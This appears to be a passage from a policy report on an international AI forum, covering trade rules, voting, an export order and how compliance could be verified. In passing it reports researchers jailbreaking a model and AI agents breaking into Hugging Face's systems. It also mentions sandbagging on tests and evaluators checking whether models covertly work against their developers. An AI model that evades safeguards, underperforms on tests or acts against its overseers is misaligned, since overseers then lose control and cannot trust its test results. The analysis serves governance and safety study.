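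The delay spread to other countries. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own version until 2027, citing uncertainty about the American timetable, and the European Commission has twice postponed the rules on trading risks for similar reasons. Each regulator feared that its banks would be at a disadvantage if they had to hold more capital than their American competitors. Altman's forum is supposed to solve the same problem among AI developers, but the Basel Committee could not solve it among banking regulators when its largest member held back.

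Since 2012 the committee has reviewed its members' rules and published the results. Many countries corrected their rules during the reviews, which suggests that publicity has some effect. But when reviewers rated the European Union "materially non-compliant" in 2014, no penalty followed.

### A design that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) for civilian AI that combines these arrangements. It would set minimum standards and certify countries, while national regulators would supervise companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

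The summary of *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the organisation and that these players' trade rules would give other states a reason to join. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grew in much this way. Like FATF, the organisation would not necessarily need a treaty, and the paper considers a UN agency, an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership.

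The most original part of the design is how it settles who must act when a country breaks the rules. International enforcement often fails because every government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing a penalty. Under the stronger version of the IAIO, a country could get its certificate only if its own law already restricted trade with uncertified countries. The restrictions would apply automatically to any country that lost its certificate, and governments that wanted to spare it would first have to agree to change the rules. The proposal acknowledges that such a system might unravel if a state with a large market left it. The American delay over Basel III suggests this is a serious risk.

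Trager and colleagues also sketch what the standards might require. National regulators would license three things: frontier models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. The authors offer these numbers only as examples, and one can see why they would need revision. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second that an H100 typically achieves in training, 1,000 of them would take

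10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A data centre just small enough to need no licence could thus train a model that did need one within a month. The authors note that it may be better to define data centres by their total computing power than by the number of chips.

National supervision is also meant to protect technical secrets. International inspectors who examined the leading companies directly might learn how to build the most advanced models, and rival governments would try to obtain that knowledge. Under the IAIO, American officials would inspect American companies and report to the organisation on how the American system works. This would make the plan easier for the American and Chinese governments to accept. But the organisation would judge each regulator largely by information that the regulator chose to share. Smaller countries without the necessary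 experts could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, so international scrutiny might be closest in the countries with the least advanced AI.

The authors do not expect the leading powers to agree easily. They argue that the permanent members of the Security Council have broadly similar interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but different interests in AI. They suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and balancing these with seats for other states. To support trade penalties, they cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

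Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country registered it. A car manufacturer, by contrast, may not know that a supplier used an uncertified model to design a part. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find software harder to control than physical goods, and hope that export controls will evolve to cover it. The plan also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

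The two kinds of trade restriction favour different countries. Export bans suit the United States because it leads in chips and computing power. Import bans give some power to countries that mainly buy AI, because American developers want to sell to them. Altman's forum, as he described it in July, threatens only to withhold technology, so it adopts only the restriction that favours the leader. Adding import bans would help the buyers only if they were prepared to use them. In 2019, airlines that had to ground the 737 MAX could fly other aircraft, many of them from Europe's Airbus. A country that refused American models would have to turn mainly to somewhat weaker Chinese ones, and China might not have a certificate either.

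## Who would join, who would decide, and what would members get?

OpenAI has largely left open who would belong to the forum, how members would vote, who would employ the staff and who would pay. The right answers depend on what the forum would do. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues proposed four separate bodies: a commission to build expert consensus on AI's risks and opportunities, an organisation to set standards and help governments apply them, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. Altman wants a single body to do the first three of these jobs. Maas and Villalobos reviewed the literature that year in *International AI Institutions* and found seven models, including one for emergencies.

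Those three jobs suit different groups of members. A scientific assessment is more useful and credible if every country can contribute. A standard has to cover the countries whose developers it is meant to bind. Access to technology works as a reward only if countries outside the forum don't get it.

### Democracies, two rivals or everyone

A forum of democracies, which Lehane and Amodei favoured in June 2026, could start quickly. Its members already share intelligence and would be more willing to show one another test results that could help an attacker. They also control most of the world's AI computing power. But China would be outside, and the founders would have to decide which countries count as democracies. The United Arab Emirates is a monarchy, and its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, Omran Sharaf, wants "trusted partners and strategic partners" to help decide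 on controls, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. Admitting "trusted partners" would be more flexible than admitting only democracies, but the leader in AI would decide which partners to trust.

The United States and China could instead negotiate alone. They have about 82 per cent of the AI computing power deployed since 2022, so for now a limit on frontier development that both observed would cover nearly everyone able to break it. Two governments can also reach an agreement more easily than 190. But the other countries would have no say, and the two leaders share an interest in stopping them from catching up. A third country that suffered an accident with an American or Chinese model would not even have a right to see the records.

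The case for admitting every country is that all of them will live with the results. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) warns that institutions created only in Washington and its allied forums would manage the transition for their members and leave the consequences to others. Görgen, who advises Brazil's ministry of development and industry, is mainly concerned about countries that may lose jobs to AI while the profits go elsewhere. This is a strong reason to listen to those countries. But membership alone would give Brazil little influence over a developer in California, and a forum of every country could take years to agree on anything that both leading states dislike.

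The founders could combine these options. Every country could help assess risks and report incidents, while a smaller group negotiated limits on frontier models. The larger group might then lend the smaller one legitimacy and get nothing in return. Letting all members vote on the rules for admission to the smaller group would reduce that risk.

### How the members would vote

Under consensus, every member has a veto. That reassures the leading states, but a forum that included the United States and China could not officially find a model from either country dangerous unless that country's government agreed. Majority voting would remove the veto, but countries with no frontier developers could then outvote the two that have nearly all of them. The leading states would probably refuse to join on those terms or leave after losing an important vote.

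Weighted votes are the usual compromise. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's share of the votes depends largely on the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them on its own.

Weighting votes by AI computing power would be much more lopsided. The United States would have 72 per cent of the votes, enough to win any decision that needed a simple or two-thirds majority without allies. If the threshold were 75 per cent, the other members, with 28 per cent between them, could block a US-backed proposal only by staying almost completely united.

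A double majority would be fairer. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of participants and of countries providing 60 per cent of the contributions. An AI forum could require the support of a majority of its members and of members holding a majority of the group's computing power. The United States would keep its veto but could no longer pass a rule alone.

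The forum could use different decision rules for different matters. A limit on frontier training would have little effect unless both leading states consented, so the forum would lose little by requiring them to agree. Whether a model failed a safety test is a factual matter, so the staff could publish that finding without a vote.

### A national agency or an independent staff

OpenAI's September plan would run standard-setting through CAISI, which already has testers, links with the developers and access to American intelligence. A new secretariat would need years to acquire these, and companies might hesitate to show their models to staff from many countries.

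CAISI's place in the US government makes it an awkward centre for an international forum. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions in Congress about the department's decision to restrict two Anthropic models. According to S&P Global (2026), when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. If CAISI ran the forum's tests, the same agency would assure other members that a model was safe and advise Washington on whether to withhold it from them.

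Linking CAISI's findings to BIS restrictions has advantages for purely domestic purposes. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that BIS restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding, which would at least give the decision a technical basis. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to restrictions. Foreign governments would have a similar reason to be cautious about sharing information with CAISI.

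An existing organisation can house an independent secretariat, as the OECD in Paris does for FATF, and national institutes can lend it experts. The secretariat would still need the right to test models itself, or it would mostly summarise what CAISI chose to send.

### Who would pay

Money should not be the main obstacle. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of about $80 million, eight times CAISI's. If the five developers with the most computing power equally shared the cost of an international body with that budget, each would pay about $16 million a year, which is very little for companies that run millions of advanced chips.

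A funder's ability to stop paying when it dislikes a result matters more. The United States provided about 22 per cent of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, until 2011, when it stopped paying because members had admitted Palestine. A forum that relied on American dues would face the same risk each time it criticised an American company.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company has promised the US government staff, research teams and a "significant compute allocation" to support testing. The offer is useful because CAISI is short of money, but an evaluator that runs its tests on a developer's computers depends on that developer's goodwill. A compulsory levy on developers would avoid most of this dependence. It could be set by a formula based, for example, on how much computing power each developer uses. National laws would have to impose the levy, and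 the forum would have to own or rent its computers independently.

### Nordhaus's club and the free-rider problem

The main difference between Altman's forum and the existing network of institutes is conditional access, which rewards those who join and follow the rules. The economist William Nordhaus analysed the general idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015).

Nordhaus argued that climate treaties achieve so little because countries free-ride. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost while the whole world shares the benefit, so each government would rather leave the cutting to others. He proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside it. The tariff is meant to make staying outside more expensive than joining, and it doesn't depend on how much carbon went into a product.

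He tested this in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions did very little to cut emissions. Small tariffs produced a large, stable club when the agreed carbon price was moderate. At the highest price he tried, $100 a tonne, even a tariff of 10 per cent did not bring in every region.

According to Nordhaus, a club works if its members share something worth having, if each gains more than it contributes, if they can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and if no member would do better by leaving. AI safety has the same free-rider problem as the climate, because a country that makes its developers test more carefully protects everyone. An AI safety club could use access to frontier models as the incentive to join, in place of the tariff on non-members that Nordhaus proposed for a climate club.

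The comparison is weakest on penalties for non-members. A tariff brings in revenue and can benefit the countries that impose it, whereas a developer that refuses a foreign customer loses the sale. Nordhaus's tariff would also apply to any country that left, however powerful, but if the United States left an AI club that relied on withholding American models, it would still have the models.

### An illustrative calculation

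A simple calculation shows when a country would join. The numbers are invented, except those based on published estimates of how far other models lag behind the frontier. Suppose access to frontier models is worth *V* = 100 a year to a country, and the best substitute is worth a share *a* of that. Following the forum's rules costs *c* = 15. The leader withdraws access with probability *p*, in which case the country falls back on the substitute but still bears the cost of the rules.

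A member can expect (1 − *p*)*V* + *paV* − *c*, and an outsider gets *aV*. Joining therefore pays if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*V* > *c*.

| Value of the substitute, *a* | Extra value of frontier access, (1 − *a*)*V* | The country joins if *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30 | below 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 20 | below 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 15 | never low enough |

If the substitute's value rises from 70 to 80 per cent of the frontier's, the country will tolerate only half as much risk of withdrawal. At 85 per cent, the country gains nothing by joining, even if the leader's promise is perfectly reliable.

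The result also depends on the size of the country. If frontier access were worth only 40 a year to a poorer country and the rules still cost 15, it would stay out at *a* = 0.7, because it could gain at most 12. To attract such countries, a forum would have to reduce their costs, for example by testing on their behalf.

The calculation assumes that a country can switch to the substitute at no cost, but its companies may have built their software around one model. If switching cost another 20, the limit on *p* at *a* = 0.7 would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The forum's reliability would therefore matter most to the countries that use frontier models most.

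### How good the substitute is

For most countries, the substitute would be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. That figure counts American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, as well as Chinese ones. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for Chinese models is a more cautious guide to the gap.

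A lag in months is not yet a value for *a*. One way to convert it is to suppose that the value of the newest models doubles every year. A model that is *L* months behind is then worth a share 2^(−*L*/12) of the newest one. The doubling is an assumption, and with *V* and *c* as before it gives these results:

| Lag | *a* | The country joins if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (open-weight average) | 0.84 | 0.06 |
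| 4 months (shortest Chinese lag) | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 7 months (average Chinese lag) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 14 months (longest Chinese lag) | 0.45 | 0.73 |

If the lag were three months, even a small risk of being cut off would make the forum not worth joining, but at seven months the country could tolerate a risk of about one in two. Conditional access is therefore a strong incentive only while the American lead lasts, and the gap between the three-month and seven-month estimates is large enough to change whether the country should join.

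Price matters as well. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, describes the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. Given the lag, this somewhat overstates their quality, but the lower price may still make them the better buy for ordinary office work. WAICO, the organisation founded in Shanghai, could make such models easier to obtain.

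Export controls have failed before because substitutes spread. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) recalls that the US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, until free software made it available everywhere and the controls mainly hurt American companies. It notes that AI differs because developers run their best models on their own servers and can cut off a customer, and because a frontier model usually needs a data centre, whereas encryption ran on any home computer. These differences help a leader withhold its own models, but a foreign government with enough chips could still use an open one.

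### The order of June 2026

The risk of withdrawal became real on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defence against cyberattacks. The US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

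Press accounts disagree about what kind of order this was. Görgen attributes the cut-off to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, but that order set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government see new models before release. The cut-off came from an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. With such a letter BIS tells one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds the letter gave:

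- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries of concern, including China and Russia

Both grounds are open to challenge. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises clients on such controls, adds that BIS had said in three published opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code behind it. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some members thought BIS lacked that power.

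Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the part of the order that applied inside the United States. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its code or weights. The government could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train a copy, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself complains of. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the regulations already exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one.

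The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the restriction a week later. Foreign governments therefore cannot rely on doubts about the order's legality to prevent another one.

The government did not publish its evidence. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Atlantic Council reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they were right, the order kept foreigners from a general-purpose model because of an ability they could get elsewhere.

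### How long it lasted

The restriction lasted 18 or 19 days, depending on which event is taken as its end. Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 18 days and the Atlantic Council gives 19. Fortune (2026) gives two weeks, and S&P Global roughly two and a half.

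On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations. The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, but according to the Atlantic Council it also recorded an understanding that Mythos 5 would stay with approved US organisations. Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the government. A European company that wanted Mythos 5 to defend its network therefore still faced a restriction, which was now informal and so harder to challenge.

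### What the order did to trust among allies

The immediate damage was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) pointed out that the models were only days old, so hardly any European company could have built its business on them. Nineteen days without access is about 5 per cent of a year. If *p* in the example is that share, and nothing else goes wrong, a country would still join at *a* = 0.7.

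The order mattered more as evidence of what Washington could do again. It made no exception for allies. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes similar alarm among other European and Canadian leaders. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary process. Such limits would also affect the companies' foreign customers.

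Reiners thinks the fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a reported security flaw, and argues that the White House would have better ways to coerce its allies than ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop selling. This is a good argument against a high value of *p*, but it also weakens the forum's threat. If cutting off foreign customers hurts the United States too much to do often, countries that stay outside the forum have less to fear too.

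Reiners also reports that the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American alliance for AI supply chains, in late June. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. He mainly asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but did not get even an informal promise of it. The EU still joined, after France had received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. In terms of the example, Washington gained a member by lowering *c*, but refused to promise anything about *p*.

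Britain's experience in the autumn suggests that official testers face the same uncertainty. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not give AISI the model to test before release, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published its article. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, then reported on 25 September that OpenAI might do the same, though AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

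On 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed a report in *The Telegraph* that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The earlier reports had presented the refusals as the companies' own choice. Whether the White House or the companies blocked the testing, the country that coordinates the international network of institutes had no right of access to the models. A forum whose members share the work of testing would need such a right.

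The leader is least willing to share the capabilities that would most attract members. For office work, a Chinese model may be nearly as good as an American one, and the risk of another cut-off may be small. For finding flaws in software, Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model, so *a* is low, but the US government has mostly kept it within the United States. If *a* were 0.4 for such a model and *p* were 0.8, the expected gain would be 0.2 × 60 = 12, still less than the cost of joining.

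### Ways to make the promise more reliable

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls for shared benchmarks and processes to settle who gets access, how and when, because companies and governments now decide this case by case. Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on one such benchmark, a scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little skill an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. If the forum adopted such a scale, governments could at least argue from the same facts before one of them cut off the others' access.

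The Atlantic Council proposes limits in American law on the government's power to suspend a model. The government would have to publish its criteria and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model. It would have to inform Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The written finding would probably have made the most difference in June, when the restriction ended after 18 days and so would not have reached the time limit. A forum could add a duty to notify and hear its members, which the proposal does not include.

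Some Europeans want firmer guarantees of access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center, as The Decoder reports, that Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. He argued that it should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by a credible threat of trade measures. Contracts alone would not be enough, since Anthropic had to obey Washington's order whatever it had promised its customers. The threat of trade measures could work better, because Washington would have to consider the harm to US trade before issuing another order.

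The most reliable protection would be a copy of the model running in the member's own country, under the member's control. The United States could stop updates to a model that a European government was running itself, but could not switch it off. But developers would have to hand over copies of their most valuable asset, and thieves would have more places to steal it from. The United States would probably agree to this only for its closest allies and only for models that it no longer considered dangerous. Those would be the models that open-weight developers were closest to matching.

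## Could a forum check that the leading developers comply?

Altman's forum would offer AI to those who "follow the rules", so someone would have to check who follows them. A forum would need to know where a developer carries out large training runs, what it tested before releasing a model, and whether it reported serious incidents. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checking what a developer declares and finding what it omits, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. To check a declaration, inspectors have to establish that the developer trained the model as it says and that the test results belong to that model. To rule out omissions, they have to account for all the computing done in known data centres and find any hidden ones.

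Omissions are especially hard to rule out at the largest developers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform

1.74 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁷

operations in 100 days. Belfield's threshold for special scrutiny, 10²⁶ operations, is less than 2 per cent of that total. An inspector who could account for 98 per cent of OpenAI's computing might therefore still miss an entire training run of that size.

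### Company reports and official tests

The least intrusive method is to have companies report on themselves. California already requires large frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, and OpenAI is developing a framework for reporting cases where its models act against human intent. In September, Lehane also asked for a legal duty to notify any organisation whose security a model bypasses during development or testing. A forum can learn from such reports about events that no outsider would see, but only if the company notices them, counts them as incidents and reports them honestly.

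ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the number must depend partly on how an incident is defined. The common definitions that OpenAI proposed in September would at least let a forum compare such numbers.

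Companies that supply computing power could report too. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robert Trager of Oxford University called for an international reporting regime that covers both developers and compute providers (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits*, 2024). He argued that it would help detect attempts to avoid national regulation. A cloud company's report of a large rental, for example, could expose a training run that its customer had not reported. This could work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, but not for Google, which trains its models on its own chips.

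AI safety institutes already test models, and their results give a forum evidence that does not come from the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates.

A test can prove that a model is able to give dangerous help, but failing to get that help is much weaker evidence that the model can't give it. Another tester might have asked more cleverly, or the model might have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when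 researchers test many agents together than when they test a single model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were working together, so this variation affects tests for one of the dangers that a forum would most want to measure.

Institutes also depend on being invited, as Britain found in the autumn. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would remove this dependence by requiring developers above a threshold of computing power to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits.

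### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who receives a finished model learns little about how the company trained it or uses it internally. In September both Amodei and Altman promised to admit evaluators who could find out.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping this promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents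 and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Other evaluators have fewer rights at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

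Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR.

METR has already used its access to learn something a forum would want to know. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the review began before the embedded team's work and drew on staff interviews and test scores of unreleased models. Tests of Anthropic's released products could not have shown this acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many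 of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He thought that publishing what drives the acceleration could show other developers how to speed up.

OpenAI named its outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from the assessors' own announcements and from passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

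| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; nothing published on internal-only models |
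| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The programme is serious, but it gives less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI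 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It plans a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential, and this right reduces the risk that a narrow review will be mistaken for a full one.

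A dispute over three dismissals may hinder outside evaluation more than the written terms do. OpenAI fired three safety employees and said they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn less if employees think talking to them is dangerous.

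A forum could use these evaluators' work without sending its own staff. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If governments required that the forum also receive a copy and keep it secret, the forum's experts could check conclusions that the public cannot verify.

### Inside the data centre

Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips and read the electricity meters, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could help. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the developer declared. Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, which inspectors can use to estimate how much computing took place.

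The sensors work best together with a partial repeat of the training. The developer would hand over its code, its data and a series of snapshots of the model as it learned. Inspectors would pick some of the intervals between snapshots at random, repeat them on computers that they trust and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. If the developer has falsified a share *f* of the intervals and the inspectors repeat *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

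1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 5 per cent of the intervals were false, 60 repeats would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Inspectors would then add up all the declared work and compare the total with the one estimated from the sensors.

A developer could try to cheat at either step. It might design fake code and data that pass the repeat, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem. It might also understate how efficiently its chips work. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their maximum speed and the developer claims 35, an eighth of its computing goes unreported. For OpenAI's chips over 100 days, that would be enough for more than seven training runs at Belfield's threshold.

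The most intrusive method is to have the chips keep records. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which protects a program and its data from everyone else using the machine. Versions of these features could make a chip log what it does in a form that inspectors can analyse without reading the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error. But each side would have to trust the other's chips, and China would have reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a chip designed by Nvidia, as the United States would with one from Huawei. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, and developers might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

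None of these devices helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about, but satellite images, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence can. Baker and colleagues consider the last three the most readily available methods, since they need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

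### How long it would take and what it would cost

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far states could verify different agreements now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
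| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Their "yes" for data centres is impressive because they assume conditions that make cheating easier. They suppose that developers can spread training over many sites and that algorithms improve quickly, the two changes that Belfield thought would weaken his own plan. The drawback is that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

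The five-year timetable is a forecast by people who work on the problem, and it depends on governments making the effort. Even if governments had begun when the report appeared in July 2025, the five years would end in mid-2030, more than two years after OpenAI forecasts that AI might be doing a significant fraction of its research. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around technical methods until research has advanced substantially, so a forum that opened in 2027 would have to start with staff-based methods.

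Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Verification could then start sooner, but the difficulty would be political, because a government would have to let inspectors it distrusts see more.

The cost of verification depends mostly on whether developers can keep their chips. Harack and colleagues write that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investments. Taps and sensors could be added to many existing data centres, but replacing chips would be far more expensive. A million chips at $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 when it was new, would cost $25 billion, over 300 times the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

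### Checking without exposing secrets

A developer's training methods are very valuable to its competitors, and armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same models or data centres. A more thorough inspection could therefore reveal more to rivals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that shows one party that another is following the rules without exposing either party's most important secrets.

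Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified. Experts from each country would examine the building, the chips and the software before it opened. If a forum wanted to know whether a Chinese model helps people make biological weapons, the developer would send in the encrypted model and the forum would send in its secret test questions. The computers would run the test and only the result would leave the building, so neither the developer nor the forum would see what the other had sent in.

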